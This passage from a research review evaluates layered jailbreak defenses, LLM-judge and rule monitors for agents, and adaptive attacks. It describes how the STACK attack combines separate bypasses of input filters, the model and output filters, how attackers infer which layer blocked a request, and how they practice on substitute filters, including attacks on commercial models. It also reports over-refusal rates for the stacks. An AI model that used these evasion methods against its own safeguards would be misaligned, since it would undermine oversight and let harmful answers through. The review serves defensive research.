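| Guard classifier | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked anything, and 73.5% of the prompts succeeded against both. Multiplying the two layers' attack success rates would give 54%, because that counts Vicuna's own refusals twice, once for each layer.

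The safety prompt changed nearly every answer, but the overall attack success rate fell by only about two points. Knowing which answers a layer changes is therefore not enough to tell whether it protects anyone.

The test also measured how well an attack on one layer transferred to another. Excluding the guard, prompts written for a particular layer succeeded against it 71.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for prompts written for other targets. The attacker mostly faced the same undefended model each time and had little to adapt to, so this small difference is weaker evidence that attacks transfer well between defenses than it would usually be. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this test on prompts from only one of the three repeats, so they have no estimate of how much these figures would vary.

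### Attacks on the assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the main attack against the whole stack, the stack without the guard, and four pairs of layers. They compared each result with the share of requests for which every separate attack had succeeded, which is the prediction from the parts:

| Stack on Vicuna | Assembled | Predicted from the parts | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
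| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and safety prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token statistic and vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

With the guard in place, all the figures are too close to zero to compare. Without it, the six-layer stack let through 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the vote alone. The other five layers seem to have helped a little, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates would have predicted about 14%, a quarter of the measured rate.

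No pair did better than its stronger layer alone, so adding the other layer would increase the developer's costs without measurably reducing successful attacks.

The prediction from the parts was too low for the six-layer stack and for all four pairs, and each difference was statistically significant. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers. But chance in the attacks can produce a similar gap. The prediction counts a request only if every separate attack on it succeeds, while the assembled stack faces one attack. On undefended Vicuna, each attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlation between repeated attacks was 0.62. Two attacks would therefore both succeed on only

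$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$$

of requests. The prediction falls seven points short even though there are no layers to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points, so chance could account for most or all of them.

Requiring six separate attacks to succeed lowers the prediction further. The random-intercept model implies that six attacks on undefended Vicuna would all succeed on roughly half of the requests, close to the 47% predicted for the six-layer stack. A fairer comparison would be between six separate attacks on the layers and six separate attacks on the assembled stack. Whatever causes the gap, a developer who relied on the prediction from individual layers would overestimate the stack's protection.

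### False refusals

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests and 400 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that can seem harmful. They counted the model's own refusals as well as blocks by a layer. The results on Vicuna were:

| Layer or stack | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No added layer | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
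| Token statistic | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Vote over perturbed copies | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard classifier | 26% | 35% |
| Safety prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Seven layers, predicted from the parts | 60% | 90% |
| Seven layers, assuming independence | 81% | 97% |
| Seven layers, assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The predicted 60% is the share of JailbreakBench requests that at least one layer refuses when used alone. It is lower than the 81% expected if the layers refused requests independently, because they often refuse the same ones.

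But the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no layer refused alone. The safety prompt and the vote probably cause most of this difference because they change how the model generates its answer. For example, the model might answer a borderline request despite the safety prompt, and answer most perturbed copies of it without the prompt. With both layers, the model receives altered text and an instruction to be cautious. It may then refuse most of the copies, so the user gets a refusal.

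Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes respond to internal states that other layers have already altered. This explanation is harder to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the original prompt before the safety prompt and the vote take effect. Removing one layer at a time from the full stack would show which interactions matter. Removing the guard lowered the false refusal rate only from 83% to 82%.

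Under the main attack, the guard alone let through 3% of harmful requests and the full stack let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the full stack refused 83% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard alone. Under the second attack, the safety prompt stopped more harmful requests than the guard did, so adding other layers to the guard might help more there. However, the safety prompt on its own caused more false refusals than any other layer.

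### Results on Llama-2

Measuring a stack is hard when attacks rarely succeed, as with Llama-2. The main attack succeeded on 15% of requests with no added layer, on 1% with the guard, and on none of 300 attempts against the full stack. The baseline correlation varied so much between repeats that comparing pairs with it was not very informative. Difficulty also explained less of the average correlation, which fell by 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187, after accounting for difficulty, instead of by 71%.

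Without the guard, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of requests, again more than the rate predicted from its individual layers, which was 1.3%. But this time the stack did no better than its best layer, the safety prompt, which let through 5.3% on its own.

Llama-2 refused half of JailbreakBench's harmless requests and 88% of OR-Bench's before Alotaibi and Ahmed added any layers, and the full stack refused all of them.

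The middle probe appeared to work better on Llama-2, where it blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. However, these prompts were for requests on which the attacker hadn't found a way past the probe, and only one of those requests had succeeded against the undefended model. The token statistic, by contrast, blocked 295 of the 800 shared prompts, including many that would have succeeded, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attacker had written specifically to get past it.

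When the attacker targeted the vote, attacks succeeded 50% of the time, more than three times the rate for the undefended model. Most of the increase came from better prompts. The attacker's search looked for prompts that still worked after random changes, and those prompts succeeded 42% of the time even without the vote. They succeeded 53% of the time with it, but this difference could be due to chance.

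The vote could plausibly make matters worse. It relies on random changes breaking an attack, so that the model refuses most of the altered copies. If the changes instead disrupt the model's refusal, most copies will produce harmful answers and the vote will return one of them. On Vicuna, by contrast, the vote reduced attack success on the same prompts. On Llama-2, it also stopped all the attacks that used fixed gibberish, the kind it was designed to stop. A layer can therefore help on one model or attack and do nothing, or possibly cause harm, on another.

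### What changed from the first version

The first version of the study, from August 2026, appeared within a longer survey of attacks and defenses. It reported positive correlations for all 15 measurable pairs and concluded that every pair gave less protection than multiplication would predict. The revised results for Vicuna differ in several ways:

| Measurement on Vicuna | First version | Revision |
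|---|---|---|
| Runs of the main attack | 1 | 3 |
| Correlations between layers, without the guard | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Baseline correlation with no added layers | Not measured | 0.62 |
| Six layers, predicted from the parts | 19% | 47% |
| Six layers, assembled | 0% | 57% |
| False refusals by all seven layers | 81% | 83% |

The average correlation rose from about 0.48 in the first version to 0.59 in the revision, but the biggest change was the baseline. The first version compared the correlations with zero, the value for independent layers, and all 15 were clearly higher. The revision compared them with a baseline from repeated attacks on an undefended model, and no pair's correlation was clearly higher.

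Besides giving each attack its own random seed, Alotaibi and Ahmed changed how they set the thresholds. In the first version, they set them using the same 100 harmless requests they later used to measure false refusals, so blocking 1% meant blocking a single request. When they set the token statistic's threshold on outside text instead, the attack success rate against it rose from 35% to 64%, which means most of its apparent strength had come from the original threshold.

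The result for the assembled six-layer stack reversed between versions. In the first version, the search found no prompt that passed all six layers, so the stack appeared much safer than predicted from its parts. In the revision, it was less safe than predicted. Looser thresholds probably explain part of the change. The revised attack also starts from prompts that already work against the undefended model, which makes it easier to find one that gets through.

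The first version recommended that developers use correlations to choose layers and then test the assembled stack. The revision supports testing the stack but undermines choosing layers by correlation, since the measured correlations were too imprecise to show which layers would work well together. Yang relied on the first version, citing its range of 0.30 to 0.75, when recommending the same process for AI agents. The jailbreak study now gives that recommendation weaker support, but Yang's own finding of almost no correlation between rules and language models is unaffected because it came from separate data.

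## Do layers that work in different ways cover for each other?

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a seven-layer stack, but most of its layers changed too few outcomes to show whether different mechanisms catch what the others miss. Yang's study of AI agents allows a clearer comparison because every layer received the same text and most layers stopped most harmful cases.

### Rules and language models guarding an agent

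An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing files. In Yang's study, each layer checked actions that an agent might propose and either allowed or blocked them. One layer was a fixed set of 174 rules that matched text patterns associated with danger. The other four were chat models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The test set had 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. No attacker adapted the actions to the layers.

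Two pairs show the main result. These figures count an action as caught if a layer sent it to a person for review:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were slightly worse than Haiku on their own, but adding them to Opus helped much more than adding Haiku did. The other pairs followed the same pattern. When reviews count as misses, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 multiplication-equivalent layers (the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate), while the rules and one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. When reviews count as catches, the ranges are 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and 1.80 to 2.13 for the rules and one judge.

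Extra judges added little. With reviews counted as misses, the three Claude models together were equivalent to 1.46 layers, and all four judges were equivalent to 1.65. All four judges missed the same 19 harmful actions, and the rules stopped 17 of them.

Yang also compared adding the rules to three judges with adding a fourth judge. Across the four possible sets of three judges, the rules caught a total of 86 actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. The gap narrows to 31 against 21 if actions sent for review also count as caught, because GPT-5.5 sent many actions for review and so left fewer misses for the rules to catch.

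The gap remained when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, although the individual miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, for example, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main test. The rules and a judge still counted as 1.88 to 2.18 layers, while two judges counted as only 1.20 to 1.37.

### Why a different vendor added little

Judges from different companies might make different mistakes. In the main test, pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. The difference may have nothing to do with the vendor, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact version or settings.

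Yang therefore added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and recorded the model version on every call. This judge covered 431 of the harmful actions. Pairing it with each of the other four judges was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. Pairing it with the rules was equivalent to 1.83 layers.

The judges' misses overlapped almost as much across companies as within one, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answers. A judge from another vendor is still a chat model interpreting the same text. The rules don't interpret the text, so they can catch a dangerous command that every judge rates as reasonable in context.

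This explanation is plausible, but Yang's data can't confirm it. One version is that judges share a weakness in detecting disguised commands, such as encoded ones. If so, two judges should miss those together more often than other actions of similar difficulty, but they did so less often. No pair jointly missed more than three disguised commands, so this is weak evidence either way.

### Why better rules added nothing

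The extra rules about cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by 20% but left the stack's misses unchanged. On the set of actions that included cloud services, the new rules caught 15 more harmful actions, or 17 if reviews count as catches, but all four judges had already caught every one of them. Elsewhere, the new rules changed only three verdicts on harmful actions, and none of those actions had gotten past three judges.

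The improvement made the rules look less independent. On the set with cloud services, the old rules and a judge were together worth 1.75 to 2.05 layers, while the new rules and a judge were worth 1.56 to 1.88. The number of joint misses stayed the same, but the rules had fewer misses of their own, so the joint misses made up a larger part of the total. A developer who chose layers by this layer count alone would have preferred the worse rules.

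A developer would do better to start by writing rules for the actions that get past the current stack. Rules for familiar threats are easier to write, but the judges probably catch those threats already.

### Why independence is not enough

The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three test sets, but 52.9% in the third, which covered areas such as cloud identity, databases and software packages. The default rules were not written for those areas. The two low figures are also biased downward, because the developers had tuned the rules on one of those sets and added a rule when a case in the other exposed a gap.

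Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding an independent rule layer that misses 6% would reduce the combined miss rate to 0.6%, while adding one that misses 52.9% would reduce it only to 5.3%. Both pairs count as two independent layers because their miss rates multiply, but the second pair lets through almost nine times as many harmful actions.

Layers can also be less independent on unfamiliar cases. Yang ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky scripts that another team had collected. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means that the weaker layer adds nothing and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Two judges paired together scored 0.11 to 0.19, so adding the rules to a judge still helped more than adding a second judge, but the rules' misses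 clearly overlapped with the judges'.

Even in the main test, Yang's equivalence test did not establish independence when reviews counted as catches. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with an odds ratio from 0.31 to 10. When reviews counted as misses, the rules and Sonnet passed at first, because their interval of 0.51 to 1.59 lay just inside the limits of 0.5 and 2. But testing four pairs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, and the result was no longer significant after Yang corrected for this.

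The difference between pairing the rules with a judge and pairing two judges is also clear only when all three test sets are combined. Within each set, the rules and a judge generally scored higher, but the margins of error overlapped. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and this test did not try such attacks.

### Guards before and after the model

Several other studies add or remove layers and measure the effect. Most use attacks that weren't tailored to the defenses, so they show how a stack handles known attacks rather than how it would handle a determined attacker.

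*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is the broadest comparison of jailbreak defenses. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, kept five attacks that worked well on undefended models, and tried them against combinations of defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An attack counted as successful if any of its 5 to 80 attempts worked. None of the attacks was tuned to the defenses, including the one called "Adaptive", which here was a fixed template with a fixed string attached.

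Luo and Han report how much each defense reduced the attack success rate. The table turns this around and gives the share of the original success rate that remained. The middle column multiplies the shares for the individual guards:

| Guards | Remaining if shares multiply | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2, on the input | 37.2% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity filter and gpt-oss-safeguard, on the input | 24.2% | 23.6% |
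| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, on the input | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the output | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on the output | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on the output | 3.2% | 13.3% |

The last four rows combine only trained classifiers, and every combination did worse than multiplication predicts. The gap is largest for the three output guards, which together let through about four times the predicted share. The two pairs that include a perplexity filter, which measures only how improbable the text is, did as well as predicted or better.

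This resembles Yang's split between rules and judges, and the choice of attacks probably explains it. The perplexity filter alone removed 19.2% of attack success, about as much as if it had stopped one of the five attacks completely and had no effect on the others. If that attack used optimized gibberish, which Prompt Guard 2 sometimes missed, the two filters would cover different attacks. A different mix of attacks could make the same pair look much better or worse. The multiplied figures are also only a rough guide, because they combine averages over five attacks and two models.

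Placing guards at different stages made less difference than using different kinds of guards. Three classifiers on the input left 5.8% of attack success, and four split evenly between input and output still left 5.4%. The split arrangement reduced answer quality less on ordinary instructions, where a judge's preference for the model's answers fell by 7.8% instead of 9.9%.

Luo and Han then tried their recommended stacks on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a mostly new set of 200 harmful requests. The largest stack, with five guards and a safety prompt, stopped all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% of those on Gemini. These are good results, but Luo and Han used the same five attacks to choose the stacks and to test them.

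The largest stack also refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the models alone refused none. A pair of input guards refused 1.2% and cut the attack success rate by 90.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and 84.8% on Gemini. Both false refusal rates are far below the 83% that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for their seven layers. The two studies used different prompts and also chose their layers differently. Luo and Han discarded the combinations that most damaged ordinary answers before testing the rest against attacks.

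### Layers that act on the same answer

Safety prompts and safety training both influence the same model as it writes an answer, so they may be strong enough together even when each is too weak alone. Two guards can't combine this way, because each one either blocks a case or lets it through.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, compared 28 defenses and combinations on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts both images and text. They used fixed sets of requests and no adaptive attacker. The results for the 7-billion-parameter version on one benchmark include:

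| Defense | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% |
| Instruction to be responsible | 12% | 96% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 15% | 97% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20% | 95% |
| Analysis of the user's intention | 7% | 98% |
| Instruction and examples | 18% | 95% |
| Examples and fine-tuning | 60% | 90% |
| Instruction and intention analysis | 36% | 97% |

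If the examples and the fine-tuning had worked independently, 68% of harmful requests would have gotten past both, but only 40% did. By contrast, combining two kinds of safety prompt was barely better than using the examples alone.

The gain was probably large because many requests were near the point where the model starts to refuse, and it took both defenses together to push them past it. Harmless requests can be pushed past it too. On a second benchmark, whose harmless requests look suspicious, the model answered 95% of those requests with the examples, 88% with the fine-tuning, and 77% with both.

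Long and colleagues expected the best balance to come from combining a mechanism that makes the model more cautious about everything with one that helps it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their results only partly supported this. The instruction and the intention analysis, which use different mechanisms, together kept almost all harmless answers. But the examples and the fine-tuning, which both make the model more cautious in general, together had a better average of the two rates on both benchmarks. The broad mechanism each defense uses was therefore not enough to predict how well a pair would work.

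Order also matters when layers rewrite the prompt. Luo and Han found that adding examples of refusals and then a reminder to be responsible reduced attack success by 30.5%, compared with 21.9% in the opposite order. The more effective order also degraded ordinary answers more.

### Filtered training data and circuit breaking

The best evidence that two layers can cover each other's weaknesses comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* studied models that anyone can download and modify. Developers of these models can't rely on input or output filters because users can remove them. Unlike the other studies here, it included attacks optimized against the model under test.

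Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training data. They then added circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states on harmful topics, to some of the models. They measured the effect with biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

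The two layers failed in different situations. Filtering kept the model from learning the information, so it held up well against fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, even when it used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Filtering had the opposite weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the passage in the prompt. A model with both layers resisted each of these attacks when the attacker used only one attack at a time.

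Combining filtering with circuit breaking also did better than filtering alone against two other attacks. One put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, and the other directly altered the model's internal states, with changes optimized to produce correct answers. Adding circuit breaking made little difference on ordinary questions or against optimized text strings. It offered at most a slight improvement against fine-tuning, where filtering was already strong.

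No model withstood fine-tuning followed by a passage containing the answer. Probably the fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the passage then supplied what the filtering had left out. Each layer covered the other's weakness only when the attacker didn't use both methods.

O'Brien and colleagues tried adding a further layer by mixing false biology into the training data, on the theory that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess multiple-choice answers.

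### Layers that stop different threats

Some stacks combine controls that each address a different danger. This can be valuable, but a harmful request may then face only one layer that could stop it, so the multiplication assumption doesn't apply.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, separated the effects of such controls by running an automated security scanner against four imitation chatbots. The first had no defenses. The second had a filter that refused requests containing known jailbreak phrases. The third had only budget limits, which capped the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. The fourth had all of these, a login requirement for its tools, and a filter that removed passwords and personal data. The scanner found the following numbers of weaknesses:

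| Weakness | No defenses | Phrase filter | Budget limits | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Disclosure of the operator's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The chatbot rejected many of the scanner's attacks only because the scanner exceeded the limit of five requests per second. These rejections make the budget limits look like an excellent defense against jailbreaks in the table. But the limits don't examine the content of requests, so an attacker who sent the same requests more slowly would avoid these rejections.

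A second test sent requests slowly, which removed the effect. Maiorano used 60 attacks and 300 paraphrases of them written by another language model. The phrase filter blocked 10% of the originals and 2% of the paraphrases. The budget limits blocked none. The full stack blocked as many as the phrase filter did, because its other controls applied to tools, costs and the contents of answers. Even the paraphrases were not an adaptive attack, because they were written in advance.

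Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full stack and found the same blocking rates. This suggests that the model's safety training added nothing, but the test recognized a block only by a fixed refusal phrase or an error code, so it could have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

Commercial systems are harder to study layer by layer, because outsiders can't switch layers off. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhabhi and Thimmaraju (2026) instead designed 13 ways of evading safeguards and aimed each at one of four presumed checkpoints. Two checkpoints examine the input and two the output, and in each pair one looks for literal wording and the other for intent. They ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

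By the usual measure, 22.6% of the attacks succeeded. The figure was 52.7% on a second measure, which includes partial credit for partly harmful answers. On that second measure, techniques aimed at literal wording in the input scored 13%, while those aimed at the output checkpoints scored 72% to 79%.

Each score describes the whole system, because every attack had to get through all of it to produce a harmful answer, whichever checkpoint it was aimed at. The scores therefore aren't miss rates for separate layers, and multiplying 13% by 72% would be meaningless. The results show that protection against one kind of attack is weak evidence of protection against another. They can't show whether the weak results came from poor output checks, missing output checks, or techniques that also worked on the model.

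### What a stack costs when nobody attacks

Different layers can also make different mistakes on harmless material. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this for four defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious text in an agent's long-term memory. The study used only ordinary conversations, so it does not show how well the defenses stop attacks.

Three of the defenses screened text before the agent stored it. One looked for suspicious phrases, one checked where the text came from, and one used a language model to check whether the text seemed abnormal. When the agent retrieved a memory to answer a question, the fourth defense used the same model to check whether the memory was trustworthy. Bhowmik ran each defense alone and all four together, three times each, on five long conversations with 255 questions in total.

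| Defense | Harmless items blocked | Extra tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase check | 0% | 0% |
| Source check | 0% | 0% |
| Abnormality check | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Trust check on retrieval | 2.2% of retrieved memories | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories | 4.5% |

The total computing overhead was the sum of the layers' overheads. The stack didn't detectably reduce accuracy, but two of its four layers never acted. One of them, the source check, couldn't act because the conversations didn't record where any text came from. False alarms might accumulate on traffic that set off more of the layers.

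Some of the harm also didn't show up in accuracy. Used alone, the trust check withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An annotator who didn't know how the agent had answered reviewed 50 of the withheld memories. After the author settled four unclear cases, only two of the 50 removals seemed justified. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In most of the others, the agent managed without the missing memory.

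With all four defenses, accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher than with none, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. Blocking one message changed which memories the agent formed afterward, and accuracy on a single conversation could shift by up to 9 points even when a defense blocked nothing. The margins of error for the individual defenses were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a real drop in accuracy of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

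An earlier version of the study reported that the trust check lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, the agent answered with one model when the defense was on and another when it was off. Changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. The same mistake could distort any comparison of stacks, since changing the model while adding a layer makes it impossible to tell which caused the difference.

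## What happens when an attacker targets several layers at once?

Most of the tests so far gave the layers a fixed set of harmful cases and counted how many got through. The resulting joint miss rate is an average over that set. An adaptive attacker instead searches for cases that every layer misses and uses those.

Suppose two layers jointly miss one attack in 10,000. A developer who tests them with 1,000 attacks will probably find no joint misses. But an attacker who tries 10,000 random variations of a harmful request has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through, and one who learns from failed attempts can find it sooner. The stack's strength against such attackers depends on how much searching they need to do to find a joint miss.

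### When costs add and when they multiply

Take three layers, and suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gets past each of them. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time, keep whatever gets past it and then combine the three results needs about

$$1{,}000 + 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

tries. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt got past all three layers, a partial success looks the same as a complete failure. Blind search then takes about

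$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

tries. The difference is like that between a combination lock whose dials click when they reach the right number and one that gives no sign until all three are right. A fourth layer would add 1,000 tries in the first case and multiply the total by 1,000 in the second.

Both figures are idealized. The lower one assumes that the attacker can tell when an attempt has beaten a particular layer, and that the three parts still work once combined. The higher one assumes that the layers miss attempts independently, and that the attacker guesses at random and cannot practice elsewhere.

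Transfer between layers can greatly reduce the higher figure. If half of the attempts that beat one layer also beat the next, and half of those beat the last, then one attempt in 4,000 beats all three. Blind search then takes about 4,000 tries instead of a billion, so hiding which layer blocked an attempt would hardly matter. Transfer between models also helps an attacker who has a similar model, because they can search there and send only the finished attack to the real target.

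The lower figure rises if the parts of an attack interfere with each other. Something that gets a request past an input filter may also distract the model from answering it. Suppose only one combination in ten still works. An attacker who finds three different ways past each layer, in about 9,000 tries, has 27 combinations to test and can expect two or three of them to succeed. That is three times the original number of tries but still far below a billion. The step-by-step approach fails completely only if everything that beats one layer triggers another.

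### A staged attack on a filtered model

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested the step-by-step approach on a stack built from open models. The stack protected Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter chat model, with one classifier that screened each request and another that screened each answer without seeing the request. The researchers set the thresholds so that the two classifiers together refused 15% of harmless requests. They considered that rate too high for most real services, so the test favored the defender.

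They first tried three standard attacks that make no allowance for filters. One rephrases the request persuasively, one rewrites it and nests it inside another task, and one makes random changes to the text. Each attack had many tries per request, and one success was enough. The requests came from ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful questions about weapons. The attack success rates with different classifiers were:

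| Classifier on input and output | Persuasion | Nesting | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with instructions and examples | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions and examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best classifier was Gemma 2, an ordinary chat model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google built from the same base model specifically for this job. A developer who ran only these tests would conclude that the Gemma 2 stack was secure.

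In the staged attack, called STACK, the attacker looks for a way to get the model to comply, a way to make requests look harmless to the input classifier, and a way to make answers look harmless to the output classifier, then combines the three. With up to 40 rephrasings of each request, the best of the four combinations tested in full succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm.

The cost was additive, as expected from the first calculation. McKenzie and colleagues used 71 hours of high-end graphics processor time to beat the input classifier and 436 hours to beat the output classifier, where every test also required the model to write an answer. Together, these attacks cost about $1,000, not counting the considerable expense of finding settings that worked. The study doesn't show how much the attacker saved over a blind search, because no one ran one against the same stack.

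The researchers made many more tries than in the simple calculation. They did 20 runs against the input classifier, each with 1,024 rounds, 16 candidates per round and a sample of 16 harmful requests. If they tested every candidate on every sampled request, each run took about 260,000 checks.

The parts of the attack interfered with one another. Against the model with no filters, the combined attack succeeded less often than persuasion alone, because the added material sometimes made answers less helpful or took them off topic. The researchers optimized each part mostly on its own, and they expect a version designed to limit interference to do better. The attack also worked on other protected models, succeeding more than 30% of the time against each.

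### Practicing on a substitute

McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a substitute stack that they fully controlled. Its filters used a different model, Qwen3, with much simpler instructions. When they used the attack against the Gemma 2 stack, it succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm. The attack cost only about $30 in computing, because the researchers could use the substitute filters' exact scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

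The test behind the 33% gave the attacker a slight advantage because, to save time, the researchers chose the most promising candidates by testing them on the target's individual filters, which an outsider couldn't do. They note that an attacker could instead test pairs of candidates on the whole stack, but they did not measure how many extra tries that would take.

Even so, this attack is harder for a provider to notice because it needs only about 40 attempts per request on the real system once the attacker has finished practicing. The fall in success from 71% to 33% suggests that hiding information about the layers helps, but the two attacks differed in other ways too, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the missing information.

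### What the attacker has to observe

An attacker who works through a stack one layer at a time needs to know which layer blocked each attempt, but doesn't need direct access to the individual filters. The attacker has to beat the layers roughly in order, because a block at the input hides what the later layers would have done.

A system can reveal which layer blocked a request without stating it. A filter may return a fixed message, while the model words each refusal differently. An input filter may also block a request faster than the model would refuse it, and an answer that stops partway suggests that an output filter stopped it. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary of the work, describes this information as critical to the 71% result.

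A later version of the study added attacks on two commercial systems released in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Both systems revealed which part had blocked a request. On Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning turned off, an attack that combined separate weaknesses in each layer succeeded on 79% of 100 harmful questions about biological weapons. The attack succeeded on all 100 when another model could rephrase the questions. On GPT-5, the researchers obtained harmful answers even at the highest reasoning setting. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

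These attacks used the same general approach as STACK but a different procedure. Persuasive rephrasing did not work on Claude Opus 4, and the researchers found several of the weaknesses by hand. Automated search initially failed against the model's input filter because the filter blocked every attempt, leaving the program nothing to improve on. Once a person had found an attack that worked occasionally, the program could make it reliable. This illustrates the gap between the two calculations of attacker effort, since an automated search may never get started without a partial success but can take little effort once it has a single weak lead.

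The tests also showed that this would be hard to do unnoticed. Anthropic had approved the experiments; otherwise, the volume of harmful requests would have led to a ban. OpenAI's system detected the harmful conversation after GPT-5 had finished its answer and began blocking later conversations more aggressively. But an attacker would already have one answer, and the researchers found it possible to open new accounts.

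### Hiding which layer acted

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. For example, when a filter blocks a request, the protected model could write the refusal. To prevent leaks through timing, the system could run every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it. That would waste computation on requests that will be refused anyway and lose much of what escalation saves.

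Streaming creates a harder tradeoff. When a filter stops an answer partway, the user can tell which layer acted. The user may also have received the beginning of a harmful answer, and might combine several such fragments. But a streaming filter checks the harmful text before any later text that might interfere with the check. The researchers' substitute-based attack relied on the filter reading the complete answer, so they believe it would fail against a streaming filter.

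Uniform refusals don't stop an attacker from practicing on a substitute filter. To address this, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their filters, or closely related ones, as open models or public moderation services. They also suggest training filters on private data or starting from a private base model, so that the filters differ from anything an attacker could obtain. These suggestions are reasonable, but the researchers did not repeat the attacks with them in place, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

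### Attacking several defenses at once

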